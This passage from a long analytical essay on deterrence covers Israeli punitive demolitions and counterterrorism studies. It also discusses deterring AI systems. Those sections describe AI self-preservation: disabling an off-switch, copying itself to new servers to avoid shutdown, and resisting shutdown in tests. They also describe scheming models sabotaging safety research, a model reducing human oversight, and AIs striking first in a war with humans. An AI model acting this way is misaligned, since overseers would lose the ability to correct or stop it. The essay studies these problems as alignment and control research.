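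The precautionary result is also less certain. It is statistically significant only if Rafah, the town on the Egyptian border where roughly half of these demolitions took place, is excluded, and the two years of data include only 28 suicide attackers. The general pattern is plausible, since a man whose house may be demolished whatever he does doesn't make his family safer by not attacking. Curfews, which also mostly affect people who have attacked nobody, were likewise associated with more suicide attacks.

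The benefit from punitive demolitions was clear after one month but shrank almost to nothing over the next five. Demolitions in one district had no detectable effect on attackers from other districts in the same region.

This is odd if potential attackers were calculating what would happen to their families. The army applied the policy everywhere, so a man in Jenin should have learned as much from a demolition in Nablus as a man in Nablus did, and he had no reason to forget it by the summer. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted. They also mention an idea from Ginges and Atran, that the humiliation of walking past a demolished house makes people passive. In that case the demolitions reduced attacks without changing what potential attackers expected to happen to their families.

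Arrests are another possible explanation, because the army might have been breaking up a local cell at the same time as it demolished a house. To check this, Benmelech and colleagues dropped the cases in which the army had demolished a house in direct retaliation within a month of an attack. The estimates barely changed, although some were no longer statistically significant. They had no figures on arrests by district, so they could not fully rule out this explanation.

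It's also uncertain who was deterred. With 628 houses and 150 suicide attackers, many of the houses must have belonged to people who had planned attacks, sent bombers or helped in other ways. These people expected to go on living in their houses. In 103 of the 114 cases where the local commander's location was known, he came from the attacker's own district, so fewer attacks from a district might mean that commanders there had become more cautious. Israeli officials also cited cases in which relatives contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save the house. These are all forms of deterrence, but only some involve changing the mind of a person who is ready to die.

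The effect was small in absolute terms. An average district produced 0.15 suicide attackers a month, so a 5.9 per cent reduction is about 0.009, or one fewer attacker for every 110 or so houses demolished. Some 700 people would have lived in those houses. The true number of houses per attacker was probably lower, because the army demolished more houses in violent districts, where the same percentage represents more attackers. Benmelech and colleagues concluded that terror campaigns start and end more for political reasons than military ones. They also acknowledged that demolitions might increase other kinds of attack, which they had not measured.

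### Punishing relatives

The army does not have to show that the people who lose their home knew about the attack. Eight human rights organisations challenged the practice before the Israeli High Court of Justice in *HaMoked* (2014). They argued that the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and that the harm to innocent people was disproportionate to an unproven benefit. They also cited a presentation from an army committee that reviewed the practice in 2004 and 2005 and called it "borderline legal".

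The court rejected the petition. It held that the regulation's purpose is deterrence, not punishment, and that demolishing a proven attacker's home is not collective punishment if the army acts proportionately. Legal commentators in Just Security and Lawfare have replied that deterrence is one of the main aims of punishment. They seem to be right. A prison sentence is still a punishment when the judge hopes it will discourage others, and the family loses its house whether the demolition is called deterrence or punishment.

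The attacker is assured that his family will keep the house if he stays at home, but his relatives have no such assurance, because they lose the house even if they begged him not to go. Justice Esther Hayut wrote in the case that courts should give very significant weight to persuasive evidence that a family had tried to dissuade the attacker, and that this could sometimes save the house. The change would be fairer and would give relatives a reason to intervene, but it would also weaken the threat to an attacker who expected his family to prove that they had tried.

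Israeli judges have continued to disagree about punitive demolitions. Justice Uzi Vogelman, dissenting in October 2015, questioned whether they deter anyone, according to Lawfare. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Justice Yitzhak Amit defended them as part of the state's duty to protect its citizens, in a ruling quoted by Israel National News. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) discusses punitive demolitions in its section on discriminatory measures.

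The demolitions continue. Reuters' *Israel demolishes gunmen's homes in West Bank operation that has displaced thousands* (2026) reports that the army demolished the homes of two gunmen on 30 October 2026, a week after they killed two soldiers at a checkpoint in Hebron and died in the attack. The wider operation had forced more than 3,000 Palestinians from their homes. If the findings from the second intifada still hold, harm on that scale to people who had attacked nobody could easily outweigh anything the two punitive demolitions achieved. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF demolishes terrorist's home over West Bank rocket launch attempt* reports that the army also demolished the home of a man involved in an attempt to launch a rocket from the West Bank, a step the army called unprecedented.

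### Four attitudes to being switched off

The obvious threat to make against an AI system is deletion. How much the system would lose depends on whether it values continuing to run, and why. It might value survival for its own sake, as most people do, or only because it has work to do, which is the usual prediction of instrumental convergence. It might also not care whether it is running, or want to be switched off.

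Suppose such a system is considering a forbidden act that has a 40 per cent chance of gaining it 100 units of value, while its best permitted option is worth 15. If it acts, there is a 50 per cent chance that people will delete it. If the system would lose L units by being deleted, the threat works only if 40 − 0.5L is below 15, so L must be more than 50. The last column below shows the most value the system would sacrifice, in the same units, to disable its off-switch beforehand.

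| Attitude to survival | L | Value of acting | Outcome | Worth of disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values it for itself | 60 | 10 | refrains | 25 |
| Values it as a means, and nobody else would do the work | 60 | 10 | refrains | 25 |
| Values it as a means, and copies would do 90 per cent of the work | 6 | 37 | acts | 3 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 40 | acts | 0 |
| Wants to be switched off | −60 | 70 | acts | −30 |

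The threat succeeds in the top two rows. But the system could get 40 instead of 15 if the switch did not work, so it has a reason to give up as much as 25 to break it. The indifferent system ignores the threat and has no reason to tamper with the switch. This trade-off is hard to escape because the loss from deletion makes both the threat effective and the switch worth attacking. Deterrence by deletion therefore works best on a system that can't reach the switch, and such a system can simply be switched off when it misbehaves.

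Threats of death are less dependable against a system that values survival only as a means than its row in the table suggests. Such a system wants to survive because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". If all it wants is the proof of a certain theorem, it loses nothing if it is deleted after publishing the proof, much as death no longer matters to a bomber who has reached his target. It also has less to lose if it expects its developer to replace it next week anyway.

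A patient system should be easier to deter with deletion because it has more future work to lose, but it also has more reason to prepare its resistance early. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that, under certain conditions, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice.

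### When copies would carry on

People can leave their work to others when they die, but software can leave it to exact copies of itself. If other systems would complete a share c of the remaining work, a system that cares only about the work loses 60(1 − c) when it is deleted. In the example, this is less than the 50 needed to deter it if c exceeds one sixth. The threat therefore fails even if the copies would be rather poor replacements.

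Thornley lists copying itself to new servers as one way an advanced agent might avoid shutdown. A deterrer would then have to find and delete every copy, which brings back the problem of not knowing where the target is. The copies must also share the original's goal to carry on its work. If the developer deletes every copy and trains a replacement to want something else, no agent carries on that work and the original loses the full 60.

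The effect of a death threat on a system that values its own survival depends on which things it regards as itself. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes building systems that want to be switched off. A commenter asked what "itself" would mean for a swarm of programs that all call the same language model. It could mean one run of the model, every stored copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces), a compressed version, or a successor that the model had helped to train. One of the two replied that some agents keep a written memory, and that shutdown could mean adding nothing more to it.

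That may do as an engineering definition, but the effect of a threat depends on what the system itself believes. A system that identifies with its weights will not mind the end of one conversation, while one that identifies with its present memory may not be reassured by spare copies of the weights. Goldstein and Robinson note that a system might regard splitting into two as a kind of death. Developers could therefore threaten something the system does not care about, or accidentally frighten it during routine maintenance.

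### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley wants to avoid the contest over the off-switch. His version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press the shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is difficult because an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will then try to bring that about.

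Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, while still preferring better results to worse ones within any given length of time. This lack of preference is stronger than ordinary indifference. A person who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound to the salary, but Thornley's agent should still have no preference even if running longer would let it achieve more. Under some further conditions, it should behave roughly like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

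Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to train this attitude in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their agents collected coins on small grids until a fixed shutdown time, which they could delay by pressing a button. In one grid, an agent could reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and have time to reach a coin worth 4.

An ordinary reward would teach the agent to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues instead scored each coin as a fraction of the most the agent could have collected in the time it had chosen, so both coins earned full marks. They also had the agent repeat each grid 32 times, and multiplied its reward by

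λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

Here i is the number of the run, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ was 0.9. With two lengths to choose from, the agent's reward on the second run is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. The agent could not remember its earlier choices, so it could not alternate between lengths. Its best strategy was to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it had.

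Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. Neutrality runs from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an agent that picks two lengths equally often. The new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained by the same algorithms with an ordinary reward for each coin scored 0. The new agents were also 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than these ordinary agents. (The detailed results for A2C, 0.742 against 0.635, give 17 per cent.) Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

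Usefulness here means the fraction of available coins that an agent collected in the time it chose. An agent that skips the button and takes the coin worth 2 gets a perfect score, although it could have had 4. The new agents did score higher on this measure, but that doesn't mean they collected more coins overall.

The team also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. In 1,000 test cases, an ordinarily trained version always pressed the button. The new version pressed it 436 times and left it alone 564 times, and it always took the best coin available. The team then gave both models 100 prompts in which they could increase their expected reward by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the new one 47 per cent.

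That is a large improvement, but it still falls some way short of the theory. The option that kept the overseer in control also offered more reward for any given run length, so an agent of the kind Thornley describes should have chosen it every time. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents behave as the theory predicts when outcomes are uncertain, or whether the training works on more capable systems in realistic settings.

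If it did work, threatening the agent with deletion would have no effect, because the threat changes only how long the agent is likely to run. But the agent would still prefer four coins to two in whatever time it had, so people could still influence it by threatening to take coins away.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a system would do useful work if people made shutdown conditional on it. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer to open the safe once the system has completed its tasks. If the system learns to hack, it opens the safe itself and presses the button, so it shuts down before it can do much harm with this dangerous ability.

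Deletion is a reward for this system, so the corresponding threat is to keep it running. That threat is hard to believe, because people who have just seen a machine do something dangerous want it to stop. In a note, Goldstein and Robinson suggest solving this by giving the system two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that it seeks and a "sad" one that it avoids. People could then stop the system and punish it at the same time.

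Without such an arrangement, the system has a reason to behave badly. Goldstein and Robinson consider the objection that it would manipulate people into switching it off, and reply that the only result would be a system that is off. Commenters on their draft were more worried. One compared the danger to "suicide by cop", in which a person provokes the police into shooting them. If the system's task were hard, causing a disaster might be the quickest way to get shut down, and the system would have little reason to stop at a warning.

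The same commenter compared this with a system that wants staples and threatens to blow up a building unless someone pays for a staple factory. People would respond by trying to switch it off, and if they succeeded it would get no more staples, so it has some reason not to make the threat. A system that wants to be shut down would get what it wants from that response. Another commenter proposed that people commit to switching the system off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would remove its reason to carry out the threat, but a system that could get itself shut down with one threatening sentence would do very little work.

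### Giving machines something to fear

Giving AI agents something to fear so that the law can deter them could backfire, as Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Developers might be able to build in such values, but an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, and an agent that valued its own money would have interests that conflicted with those of the person it worked for. Developers would then be deliberately creating the kind of conflict that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, exists largely to manage.

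Kolt adds that much of the harm from AI agents comes from incompetence. If a customer service agent misstates the refund policy because it has never seen a case like the customer's, threatening to delete it will not make it more accurate. Shutting down an agent that important work depends on may also do its owner serious harm, which makes the threat less credible to an agent that understands this.

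Of his two examples, a built-in love of freedom is more dangerous than a concern for money. Researchers have already seen some models resist shutdown in simple tests. A love of freedom would strengthen that tendency and weaken shutdown as the main safeguard against every other kind of misbehaviour. An agent that cared about its money might hide some of it or cheat its user, which would be serious, but people could still switch it off.

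## Threatening an opponent's goals and offering it something to lose

Most opponents already want something badly, and a deterrer can threaten to keep it from them. A rebel movement that accepts the deaths of its fighters may still fear losing its chance of self-rule. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state can use this fear to restrain groups that would ignore a threat to life or property.

### Four kinds of group

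They ask two questions about each group. The first is how strongly it is motivated, meaning how much its members value their political goals over everything else, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. The second is whether the state making the threat could accept any of those goals. Both are matters of degree, but treating each as a yes-or-no question gives four kinds of group.

| | The state could accept some of its goals | Its goals are the exact opposite of the state's |
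|---|---|---|
| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| **Very strong motivation** | Threaten its cause, and offer to leave part of the cause alone | Punishment cannot deter it, though it may wait for a better moment |

Denial can help against all four, because a better-protected target makes terrorism less rewarding for anyone.

The same group can fall into different categories for different states. Hamas and Israel may want opposite things, but the United States has much less at stake in their conflict. Hamas might therefore turn down an alliance with al-Qaeda to keep the United States from intervening more heavily against it. Trager and Zagorcheva think most groups on the American terrorist list care mainly about a local struggle.

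Strong motivation can make such a threat more effective. Suppose a rebel group is deciding whether to help a foreign terrorist network, and expects a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it does. Staying out changes nothing for the group, so that option is valued at zero. The last two columns compare a group that values self-rule at 100 with one that values it at 1,000.

| What it gains by helping | Punishment | Value of helping if self-rule is worth 100 | Value of helping if self-rule is worth 1,000 |
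|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points' better chance of self-rule | Loses property worth 30 | 5 − 15 = −10 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| A favour worth 20, unrelated to self-rule | 20 points' worse chance of self-rule | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 100 = −80 |
| 5 points' better chance of self-rule | 20 points' worse chance of self-rule | 5 − 10 = −5 | 50 − 100 = −50 |

The threat to property deters only the less committed group. The threat to self-rule deters only the more committed group when the forbidden act would gain an unrelated favour. In the last row, both groups refrain because stronger motivation multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. So commitment to a cause makes a group easier to deter mainly when the forbidden act serves an aim it cares about less.

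Trager and Zagorcheva suspect that many alliances between terrorist groups serve lesser aims. In 2001 Colombia arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army on suspicion of training Marxist guerrillas in urban bombing. The IRA probably had not adopted the guerrillas' cause, so it was presumably getting something in return.

A state can often damage a cause without finding the people who fight for it. It can arm the government they are fighting, press that government not to make concessions, or help a rival movement. This avoids much of the problem of opponents having no return address.

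The offer matters as much as the threat, and it works best if the state can later take back what it gave. Tolerating a group's control of a province gives the group something to lose, whereas releasing captured militants strengthens it without giving the state any further leverage.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. According to intelligence sources they cite, the group had opened its main camp to foreign fighters at Osama bin Laden's request. It also had links with Jemaah Islamiah, the South-East Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombing. The MILF is a useful test because it had evidently been willing to help such networks.

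Force had not made the MILF give up. The group kept fighting after the Philippine army overran its main camp in 2000. Trager and Zagorcheva report that the government's "all out war" left 90,000 civilians homeless and pushed the group towards an alliance with communist rebels.

After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) added to the American terrorist list, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. At the same time, the Philippine government was negotiating with the MILF over self-rule, a goal that Washington had little reason to oppose.

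In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a smaller kidnapping group, and on a gang that had broken away from the MILF.

For comparison, some 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops attacked Abu Sayyaf in the first half of 2002. They killed several hundred members, but the leaders mostly survived and moved to another island. Two of the three hostages the troops had come to free died.

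The MILF case is encouraging, but the threats may be only part of the explanation. Peace talks had begun before September 2001, and the group had condemned the attacks on New York and Washington. The ambassador's warning about aid came almost a year after the promise to help with arrests, so the Americans evidently thought the links still existed.

The later record is mixed. Trager and Zagorcheva expected a final draft of the peace settlement by mid-2006, but fighting resumed in 2008 and the two sides signed a comprehensive agreement only in 2014. In January 2015 police commandos killed a wanted Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker in Mamasapano, where both the MILF and a breakaway faction operated. Forty-four commandos died in the fighting that followed. The bomb-maker's presence there suggests that the threats had not fully persuaded the MILF to keep such men out of its territory, although the breakaway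 faction may have been the one protecting him.

The political bargain has lasted better. The region elected its first parliament in September 2026, and two rival parties linked to the former rebels led the count (ABC News, *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election held in southern Philippine region*, 2026). The next month, Murcia (2026), in *Expert*, reported that around 14,000 MILF fighters had still not gone through disarmament and that a political scientist feared the peace could still collapse. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met the group's leaders in November to discuss how to sustain it (Guay, *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*, 2026).

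Each side now has something to lose. The former rebels would lose their place in a regional government if they went back to war, and Manila would face thousands of experienced fighters if it broke its promises. This is close to what Trager and Zagorcheva recommended, though its success seems due at least as much to concessions as to threats.

### Limits on the fighting in Lebanon

Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah had little to offer each other politically, but both could prefer a limited war to an unlimited one. In the early 1990s each side answered successful attacks on its forces by attacking the other's civilians. In 1996 Israel tried to break Hezbollah with a heavy bombardment, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets throughout. About 400,000 Lebanese fled north, and the bombardment killed 102 people sheltering in a United Nations compound.

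The bombardment ended when the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, brokered an understanding. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its local ally, the South Lebanon Army, agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah could still fight Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon, and it continued to do so. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote in 2005 that the agreement had generally held. In their view, Hezbollah feared losing its ability to continue the struggle more than losing lives.

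Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 also gave Hezbollah much less reason to fight, so the quiet that followed is weaker evidence of deterrence. The quiet ended in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared, when Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a raid across the border. Israel went to war, and Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid had he known it would lead to such a war. If he was honest, Israel had the means to deter him but had not convinced him that it would use them.

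The border then stayed mostly calm until October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing on Israel in support of Hamas. The fighting grew into another full war in 2024, in which Israel killed Nasrallah. Mutual threats seem to have restrained a highly motivated group for years at a time, but they failed when Hezbollah misjudged Israel and again when an ally went to war.

### Groups that are only waiting

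Trager and Zagorcheva think that only parts of al-Qaeda combine very strong motivation with aims exactly opposed to those of the United States. Even such a group may hold back for a while to build up strength for a bigger attack, which Trager and Zagorcheva call temporary deterrence.

Suppose an attack now has a 10 per cent chance of gaining the group 100 and a 50 per cent chance of bringing a punishment worth −60. Attacking now is worth 10 − 30 = −20. The group expects that in five years it will have a 60 per cent chance of success and only a 20 per cent chance of punishment, so attacking would be worth 60 − 12 = 48. If the state has a 30 per cent chance of breaking up the group before then, and a broken-up group gets nothing, waiting is worth 0.7 × 48 = 33.6.

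A group with a peaceful alternative worth 15 would therefore keep quiet for five years and then attack. Until then, deterrence would appear to the state to be working. If the state could raise the chance of breaking up the group to about 70 per cent, peace would become the group's better choice. But a group that sees no value in peace will keep preparing as long as it has any chance of escaping notice.

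Trager and Zagorcheva warn that such a lull can make a state complacent before a worse attack. They suggest it might help explain why terrorists in the 1990s attacked less often but killed more people per attack, though other explanations are possible. They also doubt that groups will wait very long, since every month of preparation risks discovery. A state can benefit from the delay if it uses the time to hunt the group down.

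### Deterring an enemy one means to destroy

Hunting a group down, however, undermines the assurance that deterrence needs, and critics object that a state cannot sensibly try to destroy an enemy and deter it at the same time. Wilner replies that a state can threaten many people around a terrorist group other than those it wants to destroy. He also points to intra-war deterrence, in which a state deters an enemy from using a particular weapon or tactic while continuing to fight it. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of the Second World War, when both sides refrained from using chemical weapons while otherwise fighting with little restraint.

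This can work if the state holds some harm in reserve. Suppose a group expects to lose 30 from the war whatever it does, and another 40 if it uses poison gas. The 30 makes no difference to its choice, but the extra 40 will deter it from using gas unless it would gain more than 40 by doing so. The state only has to convince the group that it will hold back the extra 40 as long as the group does not use gas, and doesn't have to promise peace.

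A state can threaten an opponent only with harm it isn't already doing. For the threat to work, that extra harm must also matter to whoever makes the decision. Leaders who expect the state to kill them anyway may still care whether it also ruins their movement's chances, so here too a threat to the cause may work better than a threat to their lives.

### Resources as a hostage

If instrumental convergence holds, even an AI with alien values probably needs energy, computing power and materials, and people can threaten to take these away without knowing what it would use them for.

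Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, makes a similar point about rewards. Anyone who fears that an AI will go rogue to get resources is assuming that resources matter to it. If that assumption is wrong, threats to its resources will fail, but one of the main reasons for expecting it to seize power no longer holds either. It could still do harm in other ways.

Thompson's model of the AI that needs zinc is a simple game with illustrative numbers, in which the AI moves first. If it steals zinc, people decide whether to let the theft pass or to take the zinc back and impose a sanction. The sanction could be a cap on computing power, a fine, the loss of internet access, or the loss of a bond the AI had put up to guarantee good behaviour.

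| AI's choice | People's response | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | None | 6 | 4 |
| Steals | Let it pass | 10 | −5 |
| Steals | Impose the sanction | −10 | −3 |

If the AI steals the zinc, people are worse off letting the theft pass (−5) than punishing it (−3), so they punish it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. In general, the sanction is credible if imposing it harms people less than the theft does, and it deters the AI if being punished is worse for the AI than buying.

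If people lost only 2 from the theft, they would not punish it, and the AI would steal. Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some theft by AIs, as they tolerate some ordinary crime. But a clever AI could exploit this by stealing often and taking too little each time to be worth punishing. People would do better to punish some small thefts, even at a loss, to discourage later ones. Trager and Zagorcheva allow for this by asking whether a punishment is worthwhile over the long run, but Thompson's sanction game is played only once.

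The game also assumes that people always notice the theft. With the payoffs above, the AI buys only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is more than 20 per cent.

### An agent that can take everything

Sanctions do nothing to an AI that can evade or undo them. Thompson argues that even such an AI might restrain itself, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more. Suppose it can steal 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or take a steady 40 a year and leave people enough to keep working. In Thompson's notation the steady 40 is the better choice if

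δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the gain from the first theft, s is the gain in each later year, T is the steady yearly take, and δ is the value today of a unit that arrives next year. In the example, δ must be at least 60/90, or two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and describes the outcome as rule by a rational autocrat. Competition between several powerful AIs could restrain each of them in a similar way if people could flee from one to another.

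This is a low standard of safety, since Thompson allows that the autocrat might also be a rational slave-owner. The argument also requires people to be worth keeping. Thompson argues that the AI would leave zinc mining to humans because it would have better uses for its computing power. But it could build simple mining machines, which might need less land and energy than people do. If they did, the AI would have no reason to preserve its human workforce.

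Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power for a similar reason. He writes that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's losses from fighting fall towards zero as the gap in power grows. His restriction seems wiser than Thompson's optimism, because an autocrat needs subjects who produce more than they consume, and nothing guarantees that humans will go on doing so.

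### Agents that want little or can wait

An AI that wanted only to publish one damaging document would need few resources, so a cap on its computing power would hardly matter. People would have to control access to the document instead. An AI with such limited goals has little reason to conquer the world, but it could still do serious harm.

An AI that is hard to threaten may, for the same reason, be easy to satisfy. Carlsmith calls values resource-satiable if a small amount of resources is enough to mostly satisfy them. He is more hopeful about paying an AI with such values than one that always wants more.

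A patient AI that expects to become stronger is more worrying. It would buy its zinc every year until human sanctions could no longer reach it, and then stop. Until then, its record would look just like that of an AI that had settled for trade. Thompson treats patience as protective, because it stops an all-powerful AI from ruining its own tax base. While people still have the upper hand, though, patience also makes it easier for an AI to wait until they lose it.

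### Bargaining with a rising power

Goldstein explains why a deal between humans and AIs might fail even when both would gain from it. In his model, two sides divide a pot worth 1. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4.

The AI and the humans may disagree about the odds. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the humans think the odds are even, the AI wants at least 0.64 and the humans want at least 0.4, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and people have never fought an opponent of this kind.

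The balance of power may also be shifting. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 per cent over the next few years, people could expect 0.56 from a war now, but after the shift the AI could insist on a deal that left them at most 0.36. An AI that promised to stick to the old terms would have a strong incentive to break that promise later. If people care mostly about the long period after the shift, they may prefer to fight at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance. For example, an AI that agreed to an off-switch would give up much of its ability to enforce the rest of the deal.

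Goldstein also doubts that humans and AIs could agree on limits to a war between them. Human enemies can spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both sides recognise these limits and have similar things to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have no obvious way to retaliate in kind. He suggests publishing a list that matches each human city with a particular cluster of computers, which would serve as a hostage for that city. He also suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, so that they would lose valuable trade if they went to war.

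### Paying AIs to cooperate

A model that is too weak to take over may not be able to wait for a better chance, because its developer will soon replace it with a stronger model that may have different goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such models to cooperate. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to obey them. In a typical deal, the schemer would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's goals, as long as those were harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept to the deal.

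Offering an AI something to lose raises R in the rule R > qG − pL. How large the offer must be depends on the AI's chances of taking over and how far it trusts the offer. Suppose an AI values resources in strict proportion to their amount, has a 1 per cent chance of seizing everything, and faces no penalty if it fails. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, they must offer it more than 5 per cent of everything, because 0.2 × 5 equals 0.01 × 100. If its chance of taking over were 50 per cent instead, no offer would be enough. Deals therefore suit AIs that are weak or want little.

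Such offers also depend on AIs believing human promises. But developers often place AIs in fictional situations to see whether they misbehave, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer of amnesty is another test. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also promised in one experiment to deploy a model in return for its honesty and then did not do so. He and Redwood Research suggest reserving certain channels or markers for messages in which developers never lie.

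Researchers have made an AI a real offer at least once, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an older model, a chance to object to a task instead of deceiving its testers. In some versions they promised up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But promising money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that an acceptable alternative can reduce deception, but it doesn't show that payment helps.

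The wrong offer could also encourage misbehaviour. Transformer gives the example of paying a model $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed, which might teach it to scheme and save the evidence to sell. The law professor Peter Salib points out that confessing may leave the AI worse off, since its developers might then retrain it or keep it out of use.

### Carlsmith's case against punishment

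Carlsmith would rather reward AIs for cooperating than threaten them with punishment, partly on moral grounds. He thinks AIs may come to matter morally, and finds it disturbing to create such beings, give them no way to leave, and then threaten them. He argues that if people do punish AIs, they should at least observe the limits they accept for human offenders, even where a harsher penalty would deter better.

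Carlsmith also thinks threats could be dangerous for people. To make a threat credible, an agent may commit to doing something purely because another agent would hate it, and may then have to carry it out. He considers conflicts of this kind between powerful agents basically the worst way the future could go, and he doesn't want humans to introduce such threats into their dealings with AIs.

This objection applies only to threats, by which Carlsmith means actions that people take only or mainly because the AI doesn't want them. Retraining a dangerous model is not a threat. Nor is cutting off the computing power of an AI that has been stealing, since people would have good reason to do that even if it deterred nobody. The objection therefore may not apply to most of Thompson's sanctions, though it does apply to destroying an AI's paperclips just to make it suffer a loss.

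Carlsmith is also more willing to withhold a reward than to inflict harm, much as a customer may refuse to pay a plumber who tried to rob him but should not injure him. An AI could also lose some rewards through its own actions, without anyone withholding them. If society gave all AIs certain legal protections, an AI that overthrew the legal order would probably destroy its own protections too, so each AI would have some reason to keep the peace.

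He admits that withholding a reward can be hard to distinguish from punishing. An AI that had relied on its own computing budget for years might well see losing it as a punishment, just as the MILF's leaders would if Manila dissolved their regional government.

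## What punishment and protection did to the number of attacks

Judging whether threats worked on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front or Hezbollah requires guessing what each group would have done without them. Some criminologists and economists have instead counted attacks before and after governments acted. Their results are generally discouraging for punishment and better for protection, although protection often moves attacks elsewhere.

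### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six measures Britain took between 1969 and 1992 to stop republican violence, most of it by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). They used a hazard model, which estimates the risk of a new attack at any moment and whether that risk rose or fell after a given event.

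The risk of attacks rose after three of the six measures, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. In one, Britain interned nearly 2,000 suspects. In another, it started treating jailed terrorists as criminals instead of political prisoners, while handing responsibility for security to the local police. In the third, its soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar. Two other measures, including a 36-hour curfew during which troops searched homes for weapons, made no detectable difference.

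Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in July 1972, was followed by fewer attacks. LaFree and his colleagues count it as support for deterrence, but the troops also took over districts that the IRA had closed to the army, which may have made attacks harder to carry out without frightening the attackers. 1972 was also the deadliest year of the conflict, so some of the drop may have been a return to more usual levels of violence.

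Each of these measures happened once, while many other things were changing. For example, the IRA received large shipments of Libyan weapons in the mid-1980s, which might help explain why attacks increased after the Gibraltar shootings of 1988.

### Israeli punishments and concessions

*Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth 2012) uses far more events. Dugan and Chenoweth used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for actions the Israeli state took toward Palestinians and others between June 1987 and December 2004. Research assistants then checked the results by hand and corrected errors in about 30 per cent of them. This left 6,070 actions, which Dugan and Chenoweth rated on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly force.

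The study compared Israeli actions toward Palestinians with 1,208 Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets, to test whether there were more or fewer attacks in the month after one with more repression or conciliation. It adjusted for the number of attacks in each of the previous four months, since attacks also provoke repression. The data exclude 1993 because the company that first collected the attack records lost the boxes for that year.

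| | First intifada, 1987–1993 | Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | Second intifada, 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a month | 7.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Repressive actions a month | 14.4 | 12.9 | 29.9 |
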